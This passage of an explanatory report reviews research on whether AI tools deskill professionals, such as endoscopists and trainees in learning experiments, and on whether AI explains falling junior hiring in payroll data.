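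Zhou says this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had also used AI. A large American study, described by Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, largely avoids the problem by comparing veterans' hospitals that received AI devices with those that did not. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. At these hospitals, at least, the whole benefit cannot be explained by doctors doing worse without AI.

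### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies for the trial between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori, the second author, also worked on the Polish study.

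The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, at least for polyps of this size, but a smaller loss is possible.

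The trial limits the Polish finding more than it contradicts it, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. But most clinics that buy the tool will keep it, so their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever it fails or is switched off.

The experienced Norwegians may also have been less likely to become dependent on the AI, because it did not improve their results. Some doctors found its sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to rely on it. A German trial reported in heise online's *Colonoscopy study* likewise found no measurable benefit for ten doctors who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, the Norwegian measure, with its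 5 mm threshold, would not have picked up the same problem.

After adjustment for differences between earlier and later patients, the less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain. Their unadjusted rate ended at 36.3%, still above where it started, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which both make polyps easier to find. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also had no comparison group of beginners who never had AI. Such doctors might have improved over the same two years, and if so, a flat result would hide some never-skilling. This is less of a concern because other research suggests that detection rates level off after the first few hundred colonoscopies.

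### Three years of switching in Japan

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept up their improvement. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". The study is the best evidence that decline is not inevitable in doctors who keep using AI, but it comes from a single hospital, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons.

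Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the same data less favourably. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody measured. The team's explanation seems more likely. If Henry and East are right, AI makes doctors perform worse while they are using it, and a hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate would miss the harm.

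There is even less evidence on other clinical skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### What clinicians fear and what medical societies advise

Clinicians' worries go beyond what this evidence shows. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, the health-information company's account of its own survey, reports that 70% of nurses and 68% of patients shared physicians' concern about deskilling. The share of physicians who use AI repeatedly each day also rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

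In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its advice in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. At least 90% of the experts who voted supported each of its six statements. Mori and colleagues recommend that doctors be competent in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and that they learn not to rely on it alone. They also say clinics should track detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI, and may consider withdrawing it if results get worse. They add that a period without AI might be needed to see how it has affected doctors' own abilities. They based their advice on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies.

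The American Gastroenterological Association has not yet advised on skills. Zhou notes that its 2025 guideline made no recommendation for or against the tool itself because the evidence on whether it prevents cancer or deaths was so uncertain.

None of the six European statements requires regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, in routine work or on a simulator, along with separate audits of results with and without AI. In the same set of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, a co-author of the European curriculum, propose regular sessions without AI for trainees. Nobody has established how much practice would be enough. Where AI helps, patients examined without it get a worse examination, which is a good reason to use simulators. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians'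 skills, but Mori had told Scientific American in June that there was still no established solution.

There is even less agreement about beginners. Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, for lack of evidence. An editorial published with the American veterans' study warns that trainees could come to depend on the tool, which would hide their weaknesses until it was taken away. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, are more hopeful. They cite a study in which doctors who had trained with AI later detected more than those who had trained conventionally. They also propose simulators on which the AI and the trainee disagree, so that trainees learn when to overrule the AI.

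## Practising with AI: why some trials find learning and others find loss

An endoscopist uses AI to give today's patient a better examination, and any change in the doctor's own skill is a side effect. The purpose of training is to build skill, so people who have practised with an AI tool should perform better without it than people who practised some other way. Several trials have tested this, with conflicting results.

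### Fractions and logic puzzles

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans who take part in online studies for pay. In the largest, 667 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more that gradually got harder. For those eleven, about half the people had an assistant that ran on GPT-5, and the rest had no AI. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three last problems unaided.

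The AI group got 71% of the last problems right and the comparison group 77%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 10% compared with 7%, though the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with reading questions, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the comparison group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

The first fraction experiment found a much wider gap, 57% against 74%, but this is probably misleading. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. That removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who could not do fractions could still copy answers from the assistant. The larger experiment fixed this by screening people before they had access to AI.

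In that experiment, most people with AI (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the last problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they had ignored it got 89%, far above the comparison group, although neither group had any help. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated, and those who asked for hints may have been too.

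The AI group had probably missed some practice and felt less like making an effort, since people don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost nothing by skipping problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off within hours, but it could also build up in someone who uses AI all day.

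In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 American graduates for correct answers to puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. During a 20-minute practice phase, two of the three groups could buy the position of one object at a time, at either a low or a slightly higher price. The "AI" was simulated and always right. Everyone then solved puzzles without help.

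The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between the cheap-help group and the group without AI could be due to chance. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI.

The share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. However, people who think longer may simply be more motivated.

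### Cover letters and essays

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with a different task. In one experiment, 2,238 online participants took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles. Others rewrote it alone or did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most came back the next day to rewrite another.

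People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but wrote better letters on both days. The next day's advantage would move a person from the middle of the group that practised alone to about the 66th percentile of that group. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter AI had improved did as well as those who used the tool. They seem to have learned from the example without needing to edit it.

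The practical benefit is smaller than that percentile suggests. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. When people compared letters and chose whom to interview, they picked writers 54% of the time if they had practised with AI and 50% of the time if they had practised alone. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because people who did so performed no better the next day than people who had not practised at all.

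In another experiment, Lira and colleagues compared AI with a tougher alternative, professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience who revised participants' letters and gave them feedback. People who had practised with AI later scored 0.20 SD higher than those who had worked with an editor, but the people choosing whom to interview preferred neither group.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 students at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A lottery decided who could use AI, and about two-thirds of those allowed to use it did. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

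Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant. However, these students were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and the researchers roughly estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the gain on that test.

A language model sorted the students by how they had used AI, based on their chats. The table compares the two main groups with students who were not allowed to use AI.

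| | Complementary use | Automation use |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, with AI allowed | +0.05 SD | +0.54 SD |
| Essay a week later, without AI | +0.22 SD | +0.02 SD |
| First test, without AI | +0.44 SD | +0.33 SD |
| Test a week later, without AI | +0.29 SD | +0.19 SD |

Students who handed the work to AI wrote much better first essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. None of the later figures is clearly different from zero, though, and students again chose how to use the tool.

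Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but wrote less and read more. Office workers may spend less time, since they often use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that AI could increase what people learn per hour and still reduce what they learn overall.

### Law students who asked AI first

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota expected AI to harm learning and designed a trial to show it. About 100 students in their second or third year took part in a three-hour session with four stages:

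1. Students worked out the legal rules from a set of materials. Half had to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.
2. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the materials without AI.
3. Everyone applied the rules to a hypothetical case in a memo, again without AI.
4. Everyone revised the memo with AI.

The students with AI did 50% to 70% better work in the first stage and finished it sooner, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They also did better in the third stage, without AI, though the summary gives no figure for this difference. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the third-stage advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first-stage work. He concludes that AI helped students understand the rules, which helped them apply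 the rules later.

The instructions probably mattered. The students with AI had to read the materials themselves, check the AI's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. A student who pasted in the documents and copied the reply might have learned much less.

The revision stage also went against expectations, because AI improved weak memos but made some of the best ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted small wording changes that made their arguments less precise.

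### Consultants who did data science without learning it

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that tested whether AI could help consultants move into technical work. The researchers assigned almost 1,000 consultants to two groups. One group had GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The other had training in web search and in sites where programmers answer one another's questions. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics, and predicting football results. Across the two groups, 487 consultants completed both of their tasks.

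Consultants who used GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those who worked without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. Their coding scores came close to those of BCG's data scientists. Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups did equally well.

Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The result does not show that AI prevented learning, because people might have learned little without it. BCG (2024) reported that people who had done the coding task did no better on the coding question than people who had not. Nobody had told them there would be a test, and five questions are too few to detect a modest gain.

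Using GPT-4 also made the consultants 5 to 10 points more confident than the other group that it could solve problems it could not.

### Why the results differ

The trials gave people different kinds of help and then tested them on different things.

| Trial | What the AI supplied | What people then did alone | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, largest fraction experiment | Answers | More fractions, immediately | −0.20 SD |
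| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answers | More reading questions, immediately | −0.42 SD |
| Wu and colleagues | Parts of answers | More puzzles, after a short break | Smaller gain, possibly chance |
| Lira and colleagues | A well-written letter | Another letter, a day later | +0.41 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations, summaries and drafts | A test on the topic, a week later | +0.27 SD |
| University of Minnesota Law School | A summary of legal rules | A case under those rules, same session | Better |
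| Wiles and colleagues | Code and technical advice | Five technical questions, afterwards | No difference |

In both the fraction and cover-letter experiments, AI did exactly what people later had to do alone, but the results were opposite. This is probably because people can learn how to write a good letter by reading one. They can see that it is short and puts the main point first, whereas an answer such as 7/12 does not show how it was worked out. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming.

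The law students and the Middlebury students gained knowledge of a particular subject, which is easier to get from AI than a skill is. The law trial did not test whether students could now work out the rules from a new set of cases on their own, as Schwarcz acknowledges. He says developing that ability is his main aim as a teacher, since students forget most of the law itself. He remains cautious about letting first-year students use AI.

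The best evidence on how the kind of AI help affects learning comes from trials that assign it at random. In Turkish high schools, students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 solved more problems but scored 0.19 SD lower than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints written by teachers did less harm. Contractor and Reyes pooled the results of 13 randomised experiments with their own and found an average gain of 0.18 SD, but the results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular product. Losses often came from tools that could do the practice for learners, and gains from tools that coached them.

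Trying a task before consulting AI usually seems to help. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but gained most on a later task without it. The Minnesota students consulted the AI first and still gained. Perhaps an attempt is useful only when the learner knows enough to make a serious one. Someone who has never heard of carbon capture may need an explanation first.

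The cover-letter and Middlebury trials also found gains straight after practice, so the timing of the tests does not explain the disagreement. No one knows whether the losses in the fraction experiments would have lasted a week.

The evidence is mixed on whether people need a foundation to learn from AI. At Middlebury, students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission-test scores gained only about 0.05 SD, while some higher quarters gained several times as much. Each quarter contained few students, but the pattern resembles the patent trial, in which only senior lawyers improved on average. In the cover-letter experiments, weak and strong writers gained about equally, possibly because anyone can follow a good example.

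### One exercise, two designs

Suppose a customer pays a company $12,000 on 1 October for a year of technical support. A trainee accountant has to decide how much revenue to record for the financial year, which ends on 31 December. By then the company has provided three of the twelve months, so the right figure is $3,000.

In the first design, she pastes the question into an assistant, which replies that $3,000 is revenue and the other $9,000 belongs to next year. She enters the figures, the program marks them correct, and she moves on after a minute.

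In the second, she cannot open the assistant until she enters a figure and a reason. She enters $12,000 and gives the reason that the customer has paid. The assistant asks how much of the support the company has provided by the end of the year, and she corrects her answer. It then shows her a worked example for a different contract, with a reason for each step.

Two days later, the program gives her a new case and no help. A customer bought a machine for $20,000, delivered in November, and paid separately for a two-year maintenance plan for $4,800, starting on 1 December. She should record $20,200, which is the full price of the machine plus one month of the plan. She will get this right if she has understood the principle, but not if she has only memorised "divide by twelve and multiply by three".

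Wu and colleagues recommend several features of the second design, including an initial attempt and partial hints, but their experiment did not test these features. The second design also takes longer. A trainee with a deadline, or one who thinks her manager will look only at the score, would sensibly prefer the first design.

People may also dislike a tool that makes them think. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 297 people to write business briefs with AI. Half had to specify their goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. Their briefs were 0.29 SD better but took 28 minutes instead of 16, and they rated the AI as less helpful. An employer that chose training software by user satisfaction could easily pick the worse tool.

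These people also wrote better briefs on a second task that didn't include the extra steps, but they still had AI, so this measures how well they performed with it. Three days later they were more likely to remember what they had written about, but that is a very modest test of learning, and nearly half of the participants had dropped out by then.

### Do these results apply to professionals?

The finding that people skip more problems is the least likely to carry over to professionals. Online volunteers have little reason to care about fractions, while a professional who gives up on a client's problem may lose the client. But professionals are often busier than volunteers and have more reason to accept a ready answer. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, most of whom code for a living, also learned less when they handed the work to AI, which suggests that the effect is not limited to students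 and volunteers.

Every trial in the table gave people at most a few hours of practice with AI, and most tested a skill or topic unrelated to their jobs. An employer can use the effect sizes to choose between two designs for a training exercise, but not to predict how good a trainee will be after three years.

Good trials of AI tutors inside companies would be much more useful, but they seem to be lacking. Contractor and Reyes say that only a few studies bear directly on learning at work, and that their results are mixed. They name three, the studies of support agents, Polish endoscopists and Shen and Tamkin's programmers, none of which tested a tutor. Kewenig and colleagues also note that the evidence on AI and learning comes mainly from education. A company could fill part of the gap by randomly assigning new recruits to different versions of a training program and testing them all without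 AI some months later.

So far, the closest look at how young professionals learn with AI comes from work diaries. LaSalle (2026), in *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?*, reports that two doctoral students at the Université de Montréal asked 26 people aged 22 to 35 to log their AI use for a week, then interviewed them. Most participants had less than five years' experience. Some used AI as a tutor, including one who had to learn about infrastructure for a project. Another asked AI questions to avoid pestering colleagues.

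Many of the people who kept diaries worried about becoming dependent on AI, and some deliberately did tasks without it to build their skills. Those who seemed to benefit most questioned its answers and tried to understand its explanations. This fits the trials, but the diaries are self-reported, and nobody tested the participants' skills. The group was also small, and nearly two-thirds had a master's degree, so they may have been unusually thoughtful about learning.

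Their employers did not necessarily leave them time for it. When AI saved time, participants often had to spend it on other tasks or meet higher expectations.

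## Young workers in payroll records: is AI behind the fall in junior hiring?

Trials can show what beginners learn with AI, but not whether employers still want to hire them, so researchers have turned to payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The economists first released their results in August 2025 and revised them in August 2026, with data up to June of that year. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of support agents.

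Payroll records show that 22- to 25-year-olds hold 19% fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI than they would if those jobs had grown as fast as young people's jobs elsewhere. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Economists disagree about how much of the gap among young workers AI caused.

### Where the 19% comes from

ADP handles pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. The researchers kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. This prevents a company's switch to ADP from being counted as new hiring, but it also excludes start-ups and firms that closed. The remaining firms grew faster than the national average, are larger than typical American firms, and have more staff in jobs exposed to AI.

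The researchers measured exposure using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, in which GPT-4 rated the tasks in an official catalogue of occupations. A task counts as fully exposed if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and as half exposed if that would require extra software built around the model. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by score, with software developers and customer-service representatives in the most exposed group.

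Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were then 89 in the more exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81.

Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with the other jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so employment in the more exposed jobs fell by less than 19%. Those jobs accounted for about 57% of the age group's employment in 2022, so their decline cut the total by about six percentage points. Growth in the other jobs offset most of that, leaving the total down only 1.9%.

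Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for overall changes at each firm. The gap by the simpler measure was 15% in July 2025.

### Fewer hires

The records show no general loss of jobs to AI. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and it rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

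The gap opened because companies hired fewer young workers, not because they pushed more of them out. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI would miss this fall in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise reported in November that AI may be affecting the US labour market through slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment-insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

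The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, publishes a monthly tracker of employment in individual occupations. The July 2026 update showed that employment had fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen slightly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. The pattern was similar for customer-service representatives. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, employment had grown most in the youngest group.

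The customer service figures may reflect lower demand for novices, even though novice support agents gained the most from an AI assistant. An employer whose novices can each handle more customers may need fewer of them. It may also let software answer the easy questions that novices used to start on.

Employment of young developers fell, and for a time their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. These results do not fit well with Autor and Thompson's forecast of lower pay and perhaps more jobs for juniors. The faster pay growth may only mean that companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay increased. Across all occupations, base pay hardly differed by exposure to AI. The records do not cover bonuses or shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

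### Automation use and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI in them. Their data came from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the Claude assistant into automation and complementary use.

In occupations where automation use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, and negligibly different among workers over 40. Where complementary use was higher, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2 points more, but there was no clear difference for the youngest workers. Young people's jobs therefore did not decline where complementary use was common as they did where automation use was common, but the evidence that complementary use creates jobs for beginners is weak.

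This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously hit the occupations in which people hand whole tasks to Claude. However, Claude's users may do different work from the employees in ADP's records. The work that people can hand over completely may also be routine work that companies were already cutting or moving abroad.

The age pattern may arise because AI replaces codified knowledge, which graduates bring from college, and complements the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. The researchers had a language model score 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers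 adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation.

### What weakens the result

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as facts about employment and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary released with the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that they consider no single study definitive.

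The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018. It shows how much the gap in young people's employment growth shrinks when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
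| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, possibly chance |

Education matters most, but its role is hard to interpret. The pandemic disrupted students' learning, so recent graduates may be less prepared than earlier ones. In that case, the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The data aren't enough to settle this. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are no graduate professions with little exposure to compare with the exposed ones.

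Young people's employment in exposed jobs had also diverged from that in less exposed jobs before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, it rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

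ADP's customers may also be unusual. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance. The corresponding gap in ADP's records is 13 points. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Still, 19% is a poor estimate for the whole country.

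The revision also weakened an earlier result. Comparing occupations within the same firm controls for anything that affects all of the firm's hiring, such as a bad year. In August 2025, the estimated relative decline for young workers using this method was about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The current estimate is about 7%, and under the original rules for selecting firms it is about 5% and could be due to chance. The decline in the second most exposed fifth is larger, at about 11%, and has held up better. If exposure alone were driving the decline, it should be largest in the most exposed group.

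### Interest rates and the arithmetic of ageing

The most detailed critique comes from two economists at Google, which sells AI and presumably has an interest in the answer. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. Nearly half of the fall in employment that the earlier version reported among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had first let companies build ChatGPT into their own software that March, and it did not release its version for large companies until August.

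Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million online job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed jobs are in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Advertisements for junior and senior posts also fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect AI to reduce junior posts more.

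A fall in hiring at every level could still reduce employment only among young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that people leave the 22-to-25 group simply by getting older. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26, no new 22-year-olds arrive, and the youngest group shrinks by a quarter. The 26-to-30 group loses its oldest members but gains the new 26-year-olds, so its size does not change.

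A single lasting cut in hiring can make the gap widen steadily for four years. Suppose hiring falls by 20% in spring 2022 and stays at that level. Each year's recruits make up a quarter of the youngest group, so the group shrinks by 5% of its original size each year until 2026, when it settles at 20% below where it began. The widening up to June 2026 therefore does not prove that the cause is getting stronger, although continued widening over the next few years would be hard to explain by a single cut.

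Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that companies cut their hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than ageing can account for. They also find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start work at different ages.

Both sides of the debate over interest rates cite a study by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers in easily automated jobs hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to score occupations by their sensitivity to interest rates, and found that jobs more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap unchanged. This analysis is helpful but not conclusive, because the scores reflect rate changes before 2020, mostly capture effects on goods-producing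 industries, and do not distinguish young workers from old. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that rates stopped rising and later fell, yet hiring of young people in exposed jobs did not recover.

The critics have a stronger case about timing. In their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the early decline. Once they adjust for overall changes at each firm, the fall in young people's employment becomes statistically significant only in 2024, when companies had had more time to start using AI.

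The gap is about the same when computer occupations are excluded, and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. This is evidence against a related theory that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring.

### Remote work

Companies may also hire fewer beginners because beginners learn less when their colleagues work from home. Remote work spread shortly before generative AI and in many of the same occupations, so their effects on hiring are easy to confuse. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that AI exposure predicted much less of the decline in junior hiring once they controlled for remote work.

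Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires, and remote work did not. The results may conflict because the studies used different data or because they defined juniors differently, Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the role and Brynjolfsson and colleagues by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't fully explain that gap, but they still list it as a plausible contributor.

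### Firms that adopt AI

All of these comparisons depend on what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not an employer uses it. The ADP researchers cannot check which firms use AI, because ADP removes firms' names from the data. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but states differ in many other ways.

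Two other teams identified the firms that use AI and reached opposite conclusions. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

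From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters, again mainly because hiring slowed. Senior employment showed no similar fall. The adopters' advertisements for junior posts also became less likely to list tasks that AI could do, but their advertisements for senior posts did not. This suggests that the content of junior jobs was changing as well as their number.

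The timing is a problem here too, because most of these firms had not yet advertised an AI post when their junior employment began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If so, young people lost jobs because employers expected AI to do the work, before it actually did, and some of those jobs may return if the expectations prove wrong. The researchers also tracked junior employment from the date of each firm's first advertisement for an AI post. It began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no sign of a decline beforehand. This is stronger evidence, but the adopters were about five times as large as other firms and much more likely to be in information or professional services, so their junior employment may have changed differently even without AI.

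*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of jobs, hours and pay. Young workers' share of employment in these occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage staff to use chatbots as at those that did.

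The Danish estimates are precise enough to set a limit. The 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots could have lost at most a third of a percentage point more than the others. Across all workplaces that comes to

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points,

which is less than a quarter of the total decline. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on average pay or hours, and can rule out effects larger than 2%. Where staff saved time, most used it for other tasks, and some took on new work such as checking AI output.

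| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark |
| What counts as adoption | Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work | Encouraging staff to use chatbots |
| Share that had adopted | 3.7% of firms | 43% of workplaces |
| Data end | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Junior employment at adopters, compared with others | About 9% lower | No difference |

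Both results may be right. Letting an accountant use a chatbot is a much smaller change than hiring an engineer to rebuild the accounts department around AI, and perhaps only the second reduces the need for juniors. The Danish data also end before coding agents became common. If companies everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, the decline would appear at both adopters and non-adopters, and comparing the two groups in Denmark would not reveal it. Still, the Danish study shows that employment of young workers in exposed jobs can fall even when their own employers' use of chatbots is not the main cause.

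### Why national figures look calm

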